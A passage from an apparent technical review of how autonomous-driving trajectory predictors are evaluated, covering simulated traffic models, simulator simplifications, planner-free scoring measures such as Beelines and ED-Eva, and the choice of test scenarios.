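| Attentive driver who reacts after 1 s | Needs to slow at only 0.4 m/s² | Needs 10 m/s², so probably crashes |
| Log replay | Crashes after 8 s (false failure) | Crashes after 1.5 s |
| IDM | Brakes at 6 m/s², no crash | Brakes at once, no crash (false pass) |
| Learned agent | Depends on its training | Depends on its training |

The IDM has no reaction time, and in the reckless merge its formula makes the van brake at 112 m/s², over eleven times gravity. Even if the simulator caps braking at a realistic 8 m/s², the van matches the ego vehicle's speed within about 6 metres, so the merge looks safe.

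Scoring only at-fault collisions does not solve the problem, because nuPlan's rule ignores the replayed van's crash in both merges.

Each kind of traffic can also produce the opposite error. If the van's driver in the recording braked to let the original car in, the replayed van brakes at that moment whatever the ego vehicle does. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* warns that a model can exploit this by waiting for a guaranteed gap instead of negotiating for one.

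An IDM van can cause a false failure because it responds only to the vehicle ahead in its own lane and makes no room for an ego vehicle still on the slip road. In dense traffic, the ego vehicle may reach the end of the slip road without finding a gap, even if its predictor was right that a human driver would have let it in. Treiber and colleagues designed the IDM for a single lane and say that simulating a slip road explicitly would require a model with several lanes and lane changes.

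This limitation also explains why Montali and colleagues call IDM agents "overly accommodating" while *nuPlan-R* describes them as uncooperative at junctions. Both descriptions fit a vehicle that brakes hard for anything directly ahead and ignores everything else.

A van controlled by a learned model could avoid these faults, but the model may have learned the wrong cause. In recordings, cars often pull out because a driver has already made room. A model trained on them may learn that vans slow down whenever a car pulls out, and so make the simulated van yield to the reckless merge as well.

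### How much the traffic changes the scores

*nuPlan-R* uses learned agents in place of the IDM vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle, and replays the rest. The scores below are for its difficult scenes. The first row is for the human driver's path, and the other three are for planners. PlanTF and Diffusion-Planner learned to drive from recordings.

| | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
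| Recorded human path | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF | 60.3 | 73.4 |

Changing the traffic reverses the ranking of PDM-Closed and PlanTF. The paper concludes that learned traffic gives a fairer test, and some independent evidence supports this. By a standard measure of the difference between distributions, times to collision were about four times as far from the recorded ones in IDM traffic as in learned traffic.

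The human's higher score is weaker evidence, because a replayed human cannot respond when traffic does something new. A low score therefore shows that IDM traffic departs from the recording, but realistic traffic might depart from it too.

Another possible explanation for the change in ranking is that PDM-Closed has an advantage in IDM traffic because it uses the IDM to generate its candidate paths. In learned traffic, planners that imitate the same kind of recorded driving may have the advantage instead. This can't fully explain the change, because RasterModel, another learned planner, scored slightly lower in learned traffic.

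### Learned predictors in learned traffic

A similar problem arises when a car using a learned predictor drives among simulated drivers trained on similar data. Suppose that 80% of drivers in the recordings make room for a merging car, but only 50% do on the motorway where the self-driving car will operate. The predictor learns to predict an 80% chance of yielding, and the simulated drivers learn to yield 80% of the time, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated in simulation. On the motorway, other drivers don't yield in 50% of merges, while the predictor gives this only a 20% chance.

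The test is circular because it compares one model of human driving with another. More simulated scenarios won't reveal an error that both models share. In the extreme case, the predictor under test would also drive the simulated traffic, and its forecasts would then be correct almost by definition.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the closest measurements of this effect, although it tested planners. It ran the same planners in several kinds of traffic on 1,000 highly interactive scenes from Waymo's recordings. The self-play planner in the table learned by trial and error in a simulator where copies of it controlled every vehicle. SMART is a trajectory predictor that can also drive. Each drive is scored out of 100, and gets zero if the ego vehicle causes a crash, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal.

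| Planner | IDM traffic | Log replay | SMART traffic | Self-play traffic | Cautious self-play traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 24.1 | 20.7 | 30.4 | 29.2 | 8.4 |
| SMART | 28.1 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 33.8 | 10.0 |
| Self-play | 45.1 | 37.1 | 47.2 | 59.5 | 40.1 |

The self-play planner did by far its best among vehicles trained the same way, and Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it overfits to its training opponents. Part of its gain comes from self-play traffic being easier for the other planners too. Switching from IDM to self-play traffic raised the self-play planner's score by 14 points and the scores of the two other planners in the table by 5 to 6. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, the self-play planner gained 6.5 points and PDM-Closed 3.2. The advantage of familiar traffic therefore looks real, but smaller than the drop from 59.5 to 37.1 suggests.

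SMART did best in recorded traffic and among copies of itself, both of which resemble its training data. Cautious traffic was the hardest for PDM-Closed and SMART, harder even than aggressive traffic, perhaps because hesitant vehicles block the way to the goal.

Testing a predictor in simulated traffic that shares its training data is sometimes acceptable. Tran and colleagues deliberately trained their predictors on their own simulator's traffic, which made it easier to isolate the dynamics gap. But a developer who wants to know how a predictor will perform among real drivers needs at least one kind of traffic that does not share the predictor's training data. Self-play agents trained without recordings would qualify, although they drive less like people.

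### Reactive traffic in training, recorded traffic in testing

*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (March 2026) uses reactive agents for training but log replay for testing. During training, a learned model moves randomly selected surrounding vehicles in response to the ego vehicle and steers each towards a point on its recorded path. The rest repeat their recorded motion, as all surrounding vehicles do in testing. Replay gives every version of the ego model the same traffic. According to the paper, reactive traffic would make the test result depend partly on how well the traffic model worked.

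The model replans at intervals between half a second and six seconds. The largest relative improvements came with replanning once a second:

| Dataset | Collision rate, trained on recordings only | Collision rate, trained partly in simulation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.74% | 2.00% | 27.0% |
| DeepScenario (Frankfurt intersection) | 10.13% | 2.08% | 79.5% |

Most of the nuScenes improvement came from training in simulation with replayed traffic, which lowered the collision rate to 2.24%. Fully reactive traffic lowered it to 2.10%, and a mixture of the two to 2.00%, but results for the same method varied by about 0.15 percentage points between runs. Reactive traffic helped most in the first second of a drive. Replayed traffic worked better for training in the last two seconds, possibly because the learned agents drifted or became too passive over time.

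Log replay is a reasonable way to compare two versions of a model, since both face the same recorded traffic. However, it can't show whether the model has learned to negotiate with other drivers, because the other vehicles don't respond to the ego vehicle. The study scores the ego vehicle's path, so its collision rates do not test forecasts of other vehicles.

### Checking simulated traffic second by second

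Traffic engineers have traditionally checked simulations against averages, such as the number of vehicles in 15 minutes. Xyntarakis, Alexiadis and colleagues (2017), in *A Framework for Validating Traffic Simulation Models at the Vehicle Trajectory Level*, written for the US Federal Highway Administration, propose checks on individual vehicles at intervals of a second or less. The checks fall into three groups:

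- Safety checks cover time to collision, near-crashes and the risk of lane changes. A near-crash means braking harder than 0.5 g (about 5 m/s²) with less than two seconds to collision.
- Checks on vehicle limits and comfort cover acceleration and jerk. No ordinary car can brake at much more than 1 g, so the IDM van's 112 m/s² would fail immediately.
- Traffic-flow checks cover how often drivers change lanes and how speed falls as the road fills up.

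For merging, the most useful check is probably "lane change severity", which rates a lane change by its effect on the vehicle behind in the new lane. The rating depends on how soon that vehicle would reach a zone close behind the merging car. A time of more than five seconds counts as harmless, and near misses and crashes get the highest ratings. The tester compares the distribution of each measure in simulation with its distribution in real traffic. The framework treats realistic motion as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable simulation.

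Matching averages is not enough to show that a traffic simulation is realistic. *Proof of Concept for the Trajectory-Level Validation Framework for Traffic Simulation Models* (Xyntarakis, Alexiadis and colleagues, 2017) tested the framework on a simulation of half an hour of congested traffic on Interstate 80 in California. The simulated average speed was 22.7 km/h, close to the real 24.5 km/h. But the simulation also produced four crashes and 2,585 near-crashes, and vehicles braked at over 2 g about once every 16 kilometres. Most simulated drivers changed lanes at least once, whereas most real drivers never did.

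The team warns that these results are only an illustration and do not represent simulators in general. It also mistakenly put the carpool lane's traffic in the wrong lane. Even so, the trial shows that a simulation can match the average speed while its vehicles move in ways no car could.

Researchers who build learned agents mostly use the score from Waymo's Open Sim Agents Challenge. The simulator generates several versions of the eight seconds that follow a recorded moment. From these, the scoring program estimates how likely the simulator was to produce what really happened. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) lists nine measures in three groups: the vehicles' own motion, their interactions with each other and their position on the road. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a tenth,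 added in 2025, for running red lights. The score is a weighted average of the measures and ranges from 0 to 1.

Montali and colleagues chose this approach because a simulator could have a low collision rate without being realistic, for example by keeping every car parked. Displacement error would not work either, because a driver usually has several realistic options.

Rule-based traffic from the simulator SUMO scores 0.653. According to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), self-play agents score 0.68, or 0.725 when their training also keeps them close to human driving. A version of SMART has the highest score in that comparison, 0.755, but its vehicles collide more often and complete fewer routes than the self-play agents. Waymo revises the measures every year, so small differences between scores from different papers may mean little.

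The highest-scoring traffic is therefore not necessarily the best for a collision test. If simulated drivers crash into the ego vehicle more often than real ones would, a good predictor may fail the test. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) supplements Waymo's score with the share of scenes and of moving vehicles that show abnormal behaviour. This is useful because a few bizarre manoeuvres can cause most of the crashes while barely affecting an average.

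All these checks compare the simulation with what drivers did around the original car, so they can't confirm how the van's driver would have responded to a merge that the original car never made. Reactive traffic has to simulate that response. Recordings of many similar merges can give indirect evidence, if some of those merges were careless.

### Perfect sensors and a simplified car

Most of the tests described so far also give the ego vehicle advantages that a real car does not have.

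The simulator usually supplies every vehicle's true position and speed. Montali and colleagues treat perception as fixed and given, and *NuPlan* does not generate new camera or lidar data when the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path. Real measurements contain errors, which grow when software calculates speed from successive positions. If each position is off by a random 10 centimetres and the measurements are 0.1 seconds apart, the calculated speed is typically off by 1.4 metres per second. A constant-velocity forecast would then be off by about 4 metres after three seconds. Real trackers smooth their data, which should reduce the error but also delays the detection of braking.

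Noise in the measured positions in the Interstate 80 recordings produced so many false near-collisions that Xyntarakis and colleagues had to average the data over one-second intervals. This shows that the noise affects safety statistics, but not whether it affects how a car drives.

**No hidden vehicles.** The simulator that Distelzweig and colleagues used gives the planner the 31 nearest road users, whether or not the ego vehicle could see them. On a real slip road, a truck in the nearest lane can hide the van until the ego vehicle is about to merge. A predictor may therefore have several seconds of the van's history in simulation but only a fraction of a second on the road. The simulator would then favour predictors that need a long history.

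A simulator may assume **no delay**. If it waits for the software, the test doesn't penalise slow predictors. When testers added delay back in the end-to-end experiments described earlier, an extra tenth of a second took the software from completing most routes to completing almost none. Brakes also take time to respond. In the earlier cut-in example, where the gap closed at 11 metres per second, it would shrink by 2.2 metres during a lag of 0.2 seconds.

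**Simple vehicle dynamics.** Many simulators, including *nuPlan-R*, use a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel. In the form that Chang and colleagues give, the car's heading $\psi$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{\psi} = \frac{v}{l_r}\sin\beta, \qquad \beta = \arctan\left(\frac{l_r}{l_r + l_f}\tan\gamma\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the steering angle, $\beta$ is the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel, and $l_r$ and $l_f$ are the distances from the car's centre to the rear and front wheels. The equations leave out tyre grip, mass and road surface. For a car with $l_r = l_f = 1.4$ metres travelling at 30 metres per second, they give a sideways acceleration of 28 m/s² at a steering angle of 5 degrees. This is nearly three times gravity, and a real car would skid at a much lower acceleration.

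After a late forecast, a simulated car can avoid a crash with a swerve that a real car could not make. nuPlan's limit on lateral acceleration would catch this swerve, but only as a comfort violation, which lowers the score by at most an eighth. Testers can prevent this false pass by limiting combined braking and steering to what the grip of a wet road allows, then rerunning the scenarios in which the ego vehicle only just avoided a crash.

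## Measures that score predictions without running the planner

A more realistic simulator usually makes each test drive slower, and closed-loop tests are already slow. According to Wang and colleagues, testing one model in CARLA takes hours, and the results vary from run to run. Scores calculated from recordings are orders of magnitude faster to compute and almost perfectly repeatable. A driving test also needs a complete set of driving software, and its result reflects the planner's faults as well as the predictor's. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that score forecasts directly, as displacement error does, but are more informative about how the car would drive.

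Scoring without running the planner can work for models that plan the ego vehicle's own path. Across the eight methods that Wang and colleagues compared, NAVSIM's overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score in Bench2Drive. The product of three of its parts (collisions, drivable area and progress) did equally well. But NAVSIM checks the ego vehicle's path for collisions, and a traffic predictor outputs only the paths of other vehicles, so a measure for traffic predictors needs a substitute for the planner.

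A measure that scores predictions without running the planner has to separate harmless errors from dangerous ones. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* gives the usual example, in which an error about a vehicle that veers away from the ego vehicle may not matter, but an equally large error about one that crosses its path could be catastrophic.

### Beelines: fixed paths instead of a planner

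*Beelines* (Shridhar, Ma and colleagues, 2020) presents one such measure, developed at Uber's self-driving division. It replaces the planner with a large set of simple paths, called beelines, that the ego vehicle could take. Each beeline has constant acceleration and a constant heading relative to the road.

Recall is the share of the space other road users will occupy that the forecast covered. It relates to safety because, if recall is low, the car may drive into someone it did not expect. Precision is the share of the forecast space that road users actually occupy. It relates to comfort because, if precision is low, the car brakes when nobody is in its way.

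A path is a sequence of footprints, the patches of road that the ego vehicle would cover at successive time steps. Four probabilities describe the footprint at step $t$:

- $r_t$ is the probability that the ego vehicle gets there at that time.
- $o_t$ is the probability that a real road user is in it.
- $u_t$ is the probability that it is unprotected, meaning that the predictor put nobody in it or in an earlier footprint on the path.
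- $e_t$ is the probability that it is exposed, meaning that no real road user blocks the path before it.

A forecast protects whatever lies behind it because the car would stop for the forecast obstacle and never get that far. The two measures, summed over all paths and time steps, are

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\sum r_t\, e_t\, o_t\, u_t}{\sum r_t\, e_t}, \qquad \text{discomfort} = \frac{\sum r_t\, e_t\,(1-o_t)(1-u_t)}{\sum r_t\, e_t\,(1-o_t)}$$

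Risk is the share of reachable space that holds a road user the forecast did not cover. Discomfort is the share of reachable space that is free but that the forecast unnecessarily rules out. Lower is better for both.

The paper illustrates this with one path of three equally likely footprints. In one case, the forecast puts a car in footprint 2 at step 2, but the car actually enters footprint 3 at step 3. In the other case, the forecast puts the car in footprint 3 at step 3, but the car actually enters footprint 2 at step 2.

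| | Forecast one step too early | Forecast one step too late |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast position | Footprint 2 | Footprint 3 |
| Actual position | Footprint 3 | Footprint 2 |
| Risk | 0 | 0.5 |
| Discomfort | 0.5 | 0 |

With the late forecast, the ego vehicle can reach footprints 1 and 2, but the real car occupies footprint 2, where the predictor did not place it, so the risk is one in two. With the early forecast, the ego vehicle stops before it reaches the real car, but it gives up one of two free footprints. Both forecasts are off by the same distance, so displacement error does not distinguish them.

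A predictor could reduce the risk to zero by always forecasting an obstacle right in front of the car, and only the discomfort score would reveal this. Shridhar and colleagues limited this loophole in their test by letting a forecast protect only the space the car would reach within the next 0.6 seconds.

### Finding the dangerous errors in 99 scenarios

Uber's team collected 99 difficult real scenarios with unpredictable pedestrians and cyclists, including people playing football in a busy intersection. They weakened a predictor by cutting its forecasts short, then ran all 99 scenarios in a detailed simulator. Eighteen had unsafe outcomes, involving 27 pedestrians or cyclists. The team wanted to know whether the risk measure, calculated separately for each road user, would have identified those 27.

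| Position of the endangered person among all road users in the scene | By risk | By displacement error at 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 of 27 | 2 of 27 |
| In the top three | 24 of 27 | 10 of 27 |
| In the top five | 26 of 27 | 18 of 27 |

One pedestrian stepped into the street when the predictor expected them to stay on the pavement. The predicted and actual positions were close together, so this mistake ranked only 120th worst by displacement error among all pedestrians and cyclists, but 9th by the risk measure. The forecast for a cyclist who rode off the road ranked 3rd worst by displacement error and 108th by the risk measure. The risk measure's ranking is more sensible because the cyclist was unlikely to meet the car.

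This is good evidence that the measure finds dangerous errors better than displacement error does. But only four of the ten highest-risk road users across all scenarios were among the 27, so a high score is a reason to look at a scenario, not proof that the car would have crashed. The test also suited the measure, because a predictor with shortened forecasts mostly fails by leaving people out, which the risk score detects. The team left the discomfort score for later work and ranked road users for only one predictor, so we don't yet know whether the measure would rank several predictors by how well they drive.

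### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, set out four requirements for a measure of this kind:

1. It should penalise errors unequally when their consequences are unequal.
2. It should reflect the task, here planning, without depending on one particular method of planning.
3. It should be practical to compute on large datasets.
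4. People should be able to interpret it.

The second requirement rules out the most obvious approach, which is to run a planner once with the forecasts and once with the recorded future and compare the two plans. With this approach, the planner could be the cause of a bad score, and a predictor whose output format happens to suit that planner has an advantage. Planning KL Divergence, an earlier measure for object detectors, does something similar with a neural planner.

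Ivanovic and Pavone use a cost function instead. It adds up penalties for leaving the lane, steering or accelerating hard, and coming close to others, with weights chosen so that the cheapest path resembles what human drivers did. They then calculate how much the cost changes if the forecast for road user $a$ moves slightly. The size of this gradient, $g_a$, is the plan's sensitivity to that forecast. It sets a weight $f_a$ for each road user's error:

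$$\text{weighted ADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a=1}^{N} f_a \cdot \text{ADE}_a$$

In their main example, the ego vehicle meets another vehicle head-on, and two forecasts for that vehicle have exactly the same displacement error. One veers into the ego vehicle's path and has a sensitivity of 0.90. The other steers away and has a sensitivity of 0.21. The vehicle's true path has 0.57. The weight is

$$f_a = 1 + \max(0,\; g_a - g_a^{\text{true}})$$

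which gives 1.33 for the first forecast and 1.00 for the second. The paper says that this raises the weighted error by 25%, but these weights make it 33%.

In this example, the method treats equal errors differently but penalises the wrong one. The forecast with the higher weight is a false alarm, which would make the ego vehicle swerve more than necessary. The other forecast makes the oncoming vehicle look less threatening than it is, yet gets no extra weight. A missed cut-in has the same problem, because the forecast keeps the other car out of the ego vehicle's way, so the sensitivity is low. An easy repair would be to use the absolute value of the difference, which would make the weights 1.33 and 1.36.

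The cost function learned from nuScenes also gives little weight to forecasts. It weights closeness to other road users' current positions at 11.9 and closeness to their predicted positions at 0.24. Adding the forecast term reduced the average maximum error between the reproduced and human paths by only about 4 centimetres, from 63 and 70 centimetres in the two directions. The method still picks out sensible cases, such as a jaywalking pedestrian and a merging vehicle. Its results also show that distance alone is a poor guide, since the nearest road users are often pedestrians on the pavement.

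Ivanovic and Pavone say that their measure gives a better estimate of closed-loop performance, but they did not test this by having a car drive using the forecasts they scored. The closest evidence comes from *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, which tried a cruder version of the idea by counting only errors about road users that might affect the plan. This improved the correlation between error and driving score by 0.17 with the RVO planner and 0.20 with DESPOT. The total mismatches were 1.00 and 1.65, so relevance to the plan accounted for less than a fifth of the mismatch with either planner.

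### ED-Eva: accuracy or diversity, depending on the scene

Da and colleagues, at Arizona State University and Honda Research Institute, did compare their measure with closed-loop driving. They presented it, under the name ED-Eva, at the AAAI 2026 conference. It rewards accurate forecasts in simple scenes and diverse forecasts in critical ones, where they argue that the planner should know about every manoeuvre a driver might make:

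$$\text{score} = P_c \cdot \text{GAD} + (1 - P_c)\cdot(-\text{ADE})$$

A neural network estimates $P_c$, the probability that the scene is critical, from the recent motion of the ego vehicle and its neighbours. GAD measures how widely the predicted trajectories spread. It is the average of $\sqrt{\det \Sigma_t}$ over the forecast, where $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance matrix of a distribution fitted to the predicted positions at time step $t$. The square root is proportional to the area of an ellipse around those positions.

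The formula adds an area (GAD) to a distance (ADE), so the balance between diversity and accuracy depends on the units. Switching from metres to feet would multiply GAD by 10.8 but ADE by only 3.3.

The team ran three learned predictors with one planner in 9,059 scenes from nuScenes. A useful measure should correlate with driving performance, positively if it is a score and negatively if it measures error.

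| Correlation with driving score | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-Eva | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |
| GAD alone | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
| ADE alone | +0.34 | +0.37 | +0.40 |

ED-Eva is the only one of the three measures whose correlation with driving performance has the right sign for every predictor. Its correlations are weak, though with thousands of scenes they are very unlikely to be due to chance. ED-Eva accounts for 3% to 7% of the variation in driving performance (the squared correlation). ADE accounts for 12% to 16%, but in the wrong direction, so assuming that larger errors mean better driving would have predicted performance more accurately than ED-Eva did.

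It is also doubtful that ED-Eva measures the predictor. The formula is equivalent to

$$\text{score} = -\text{ADE} + P_c\,(\text{GAD} + \text{ADE})$$

$P_c$ depends on the traffic, not on the forecast, and a higher $P_c$ raises the score of any forecast because neither GAD nor ADE can be negative. When Da and colleagues removed the network that supplies $P_c$, the correlation became negative for two of the three predictors. Much of ED-Eva's success may therefore come from giving higher scores in scenes where the car drives well whatever the forecast. Correlating $P_c$ alone with the driving score would show how much.

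The correlations also appear to be computed across scenes, for one predictor at a time. They show whether a predictor such as MTR gets better ED-Eva scores in the scenes where the car drives better. The paper's stated aim is to choose between predictors, and for that the average scores of many predictors would have to correlate with their average driving performance.

### Could speed explain why larger errors went with better driving?

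Displacement error grows with speed. If a predictor misjudges every vehicle's speed by 10%, its forecast three seconds ahead is off by 1.5 metres for a car travelling at 5 metres per second and by 4.5 metres for one at 15. The ego vehicle also tends to drive faster in faster traffic, and the driving score, which Da and colleagues adopted from Tran and colleagues, rewards speed. A fast road could therefore produce both large errors and high scores without the errors improving the driving.

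Their results allow a partial test, because they also give correlations for each part of the driving score.

| Correlation of ADE with | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | +0.29 | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| Jerk | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Collisions | −0.12 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Overall driving score | +0.34 | +0.37 | +0.40 |

Larger errors went with higher efficiency, as expected if speed explains the effect. But for all three predictors, errors correlate more strongly with the overall score than with efficiency, which could not happen if the whole effect came through the ego vehicle's speed in this narrow sense. Most of the rest seems to come from comfort, since larger errors also went with less jerk.

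Differences in how freely traffic flows could explain all three rows. In a queue, forecasts are accurate because cars don't move far, but the ego vehicle keeps stopping and starting close to other cars. On an open road, forecast errors are larger, but the ego vehicle drives more smoothly and has more room. This seems the most likely explanation, though Da and colleagues did not control for traffic speed. Repeating the analysis among scenes with similar traffic speeds would test it. If the positive correlation disappeared, the result would not be evidence against accurate forecasts.

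### Highways as "simple" scenes

The merging test by Mozaffari and colleagues shows that highway scenes are not always simple, although Da and colleagues use highways as their example of a simple scene. ED-Eva could handle merges if its network classified them as critical, since the classification depends on the traffic rather than the type of road. But the network may miss them, because it represents traffic as a graph that links two vehicles only if they are within 5 metres of each other at the start of the observation. In the reckless merge described earlier, the graph would not link the van to the ego vehicle, even though the van was 15 metres behind and closing at 10 metres per second. The network might still detect the danger from each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, which it also receives, but a 5-metre limit suits slow city traffic much better than highways.

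The tests don't settle the question either. The nuScenes recordings come from Boston and Singapore, and the team trained the network on scenes from a simulator. They report that 89% of the scenes the network classified as critical were in fact critical. This figure, the precision, leaves out the critical scenes that the network missed. If it failed to flag a merge as critical, ED-Eva would score the forecasts mainly by ADE, despite ADE's weaknesses in interactive traffic.

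### Testing who goes first

When the ego vehicle and the van are heading for the same stretch of road, the planner mainly needs a prediction of which will arrive first. *Mode Collapse Happens* tests that prediction directly. It uses joint predictions, in which each possible future covers all the vehicles, because separate forecasts for each vehicle don't determine the order.

The order follows from how the direction from one vehicle to the other turns over time. If $\theta_t$ is that direction at step $t$, the total turn is

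$$\Delta\theta = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)$$

Suppose the ego vehicle is on a slip road and the van is level with it on the left. If the ego vehicle goes first, the van ends up behind it, so the direction from the ego vehicle to the van turns anticlockwise. If the van goes first, that direction turns clockwise. The sign of $\Delta\theta$ therefore shows which vehicle goes first, regardless of how many metres the forecast is off.

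The test includes only pairs of vehicles that start on separate paths and reach a shared stretch within six seconds of each other. It ends once it is inevitable which vehicle will go first. To find that moment, the program speeds up one vehicle and slows down the other, within comfortable limits, and checks whether either could still go first without a collision. Only 351 of the 16,756 pairs in nuScenes qualified, and 41 of these were in the validation set.

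The table compares AgentFormer, a neural network that gives five joint futures, with a constant-velocity predictor, over six seconds.

| | AgentFormer | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely future has the right order | 74.0% | 80.6% |
| At least one future has the right order | 89.3% | 80.6% |
| ADE of the most likely future | 3.88 m | 3.64 m |
| Joint minADE | 2.86 m | 3.64 m |

For a planner that uses only the most likely future, constant-velocity extrapolation was the better choice. Just before the order became inevitable, AgentFormer still had it wrong in four of the 41 pairs, while constant velocity had it wrong in one. A planner that prepares for several futures would do better with AgentFormer, although in 70% of time steps AgentFormer's five predicted futures left out an order that was still possible. The paper calls this mode collapse. It is not always a fault, since a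 possible order may be very unlikely.

The paper's claim that these results contradict joint minADE, which ranks AgentFormer first, is only partly right. For these two models, error and order give the same winner when both are measured on the most likely future, and also when both are measured on the best of five. A third model provides stronger evidence of a contradiction. It was given every vehicle's route but not its speed, and its predicted futures always included the right order, yet its joint minADE was 3.56 metres, much worse than AgentFormer's.

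With 41 pairs, the difference between four errors and one could easily be luck. For most pairs, the recording also starts only shortly before the outcome is settled, and only six pairs have the full six seconds. Drone recordings of merges would suit this test better because they keep both vehicles in view for longer.

### Manoeuvres first, then control

Siebinga and colleagues check driver models in two steps, which cover more than the order of two vehicles. The first step checks the choice of manoeuvre (the tactical level), and the second checks its execution (the operational level). Only the cases that pass the first step go on to the second, because an average safety margin means little if it includes drives that end off the road.

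They tried this on a driver model from an earlier, influential controller. In the model, drivers maximise a reward for keeping their speed, staying in lane and on the road, and avoiding collisions, with weights learned from recorded driving. The team fitted a separate version of the model to each of 5,581 lane changes to the left from the highD motorway recordings. The fitting failed for 2,302. The team put each of the other 3,279 versions back into the situation it had been fitted to and gave it the exact future path of every other vehicle.

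| What the model did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the human had | 40.2% |
| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle in front | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

Staying in lane may be a reasonable alternative, since another driver might have done the same. The collisions and road departures, 41.7% in total, are clear failures.

The lane changes that did match broadly resembled human ones but left much less room. When the vehicle crossed the lane marking, the inverse time to collision averaged 0.47 per second for the model and 0.19 for the human drivers, which correspond to about 2.1 and 5.3 seconds to collision. A controller relying on the model would predict far more aggressive behavior from other drivers than they actually show, and might become too cautious.

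The two-level check also helped the team find the cause. The model's collision penalty depends only on distance, so a human who moves into a gap in the next lane enters the penalised area. The model can fit this behaviour only if the penalty is very low. With such a low penalty, the simulated driver stays in lane and runs into the vehicle ahead. Siebinga and colleagues suggest a penalty based on time to collision instead.

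The failure rate probably overstates how weak such models are in general. This one planned only 0.2 seconds ahead, or about 6 metres at motorway speed, which is far too short to include the benefit of overtaking a truck. The team acknowledged this and left longer horizons for later work. They also could not say how much of the mismatch would matter in a car, because that depends on the controller.

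### Errors that each measure can miss

| Measure | Example of an error it can miss |
|---|---|
| Beelines | An unexpected cut-in 40 metres ahead, because the grid in Uber's test was only 30 metres long |
| Planning-weighted error | A bad forecast for the second-closest vehicle, because the forecast term in the cost function considers only the closest one |
| ED-Eva | Forecasts scattered over places where no driver would go, because any spread counts as diversity |
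| Order test | A van forecast to follow two seconds behind the ego vehicle that really follows half a second behind |
| Manoeuvre and control check | A wrong response to a kind of merge that the recordings do not contain |

Some of these gaps are easy to close. A longer grid would let Beelines cover motorway speeds, and Da and colleagues suggest limiting GAD to positions that a vehicle could physically reach. Others come from leaving out the planner. None of the five measures penalises a forecast that arrives 200 milliseconds late, and none shows how the car would recover after a bad forecast put it in the wrong place. Only the order test comes with a check for forecasts that keep changing from one moment to the next.

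Developers can also train a predictor on Beelines or the planning-weighted error, because both supply the gradients that training needs. This may well produce better predictors. But a predictor trained on a measure will tend to score well on it even where the measure is wrong, so the developer would need a different test, preferably closed-loop, to find out whether the car drives any better.

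## Which scenarios are tested, and how many runs are enough

A closed-loop test only shows how the car drives in the scenarios tested. Even if those scenarios are well chosen, a few dozen runs leave a wide margin of error.

### Building a set of merges and cut-ins

Testers can take scenarios from recordings by cutting short stretches out of a dataset such as highD or exiD and replacing one recorded car with the ego vehicle. If they pick the stretches at random, each kind of situation appears about as often as it does on the recorded road. But most stretches contain little interaction, so testers usually keep only the interesting ones. The share of failures is then a rate per interesting scene, not per kilometre.

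Testers can also describe a manoeuvre by a few numbers and vary them. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) describes a cut-in by the other car's speed, the gap it leaves, and the time to collision as it crosses the lane marking. Instrumented cars in Michigan had recorded 403,581 lane changes in front of them, and the gap was closing in about 174,000 of these. The paper fits a probability distribution to each quantity, so a program can draw new cut-ins that are roughly as frequent and as sharp as the real ones.

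A simpler approach is to test every combination of values on a fixed grid, but the number of scenarios grows quickly as more quantities are varied. With ten values per quantity, three quantities give 1,000 scenarios and six give a million. For this reason, official tests of automatic emergency braking use a short list of fixed cases. Zhao and colleagues accept that such lists are repeatable and quick, but warn that developers can tune a car to do well on them.

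The third method is to search for failures. An optimiser changes the gap and the speeds until the ego vehicle crashes, which can expose a weakness in far fewer runs than random sampling. It may also find crashes that no driver could avoid, such as when a car cuts in 3 metres ahead while travelling 15 metres per second slower. Zhao and colleagues object that the worst case is of little use for judging risk unless one knows how often it occurs. Searching therefore works well for finding faults in a predictor but poorly for comparing two predictors or estimating a crash rate.

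### What an average over ordinary driving hides

The more ordinary driving a test contains, the more easily its average score hides crashes. If only 20 of 1,000 motorway drives contain a sharp cut-in, a car that crashes in half of those 20 and otherwise drives perfectly still scores 0.99 under nuPlan's rules.

Prediction errors average out in the same way. Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles*, compared three predictors on Waymo's public recordings. Waymo's prediction competition scores only road users chosen for interesting behaviour, about 7% of the trajectories. The team also scored the other 93%. One of the predictors, LSTM, is a small neural network that uses only a vehicle's own past motion. Another, MotionCNN, which came third in the competition, also uses the map and the surrounding traffic.

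| minADE for vehicles | Selected 7% | Remaining 93% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 3.89 m | 0.64 m |
| LSTM | 2.03 m | 0.39 m |
| MotionCNN | 1.48 m | 0.81 m |

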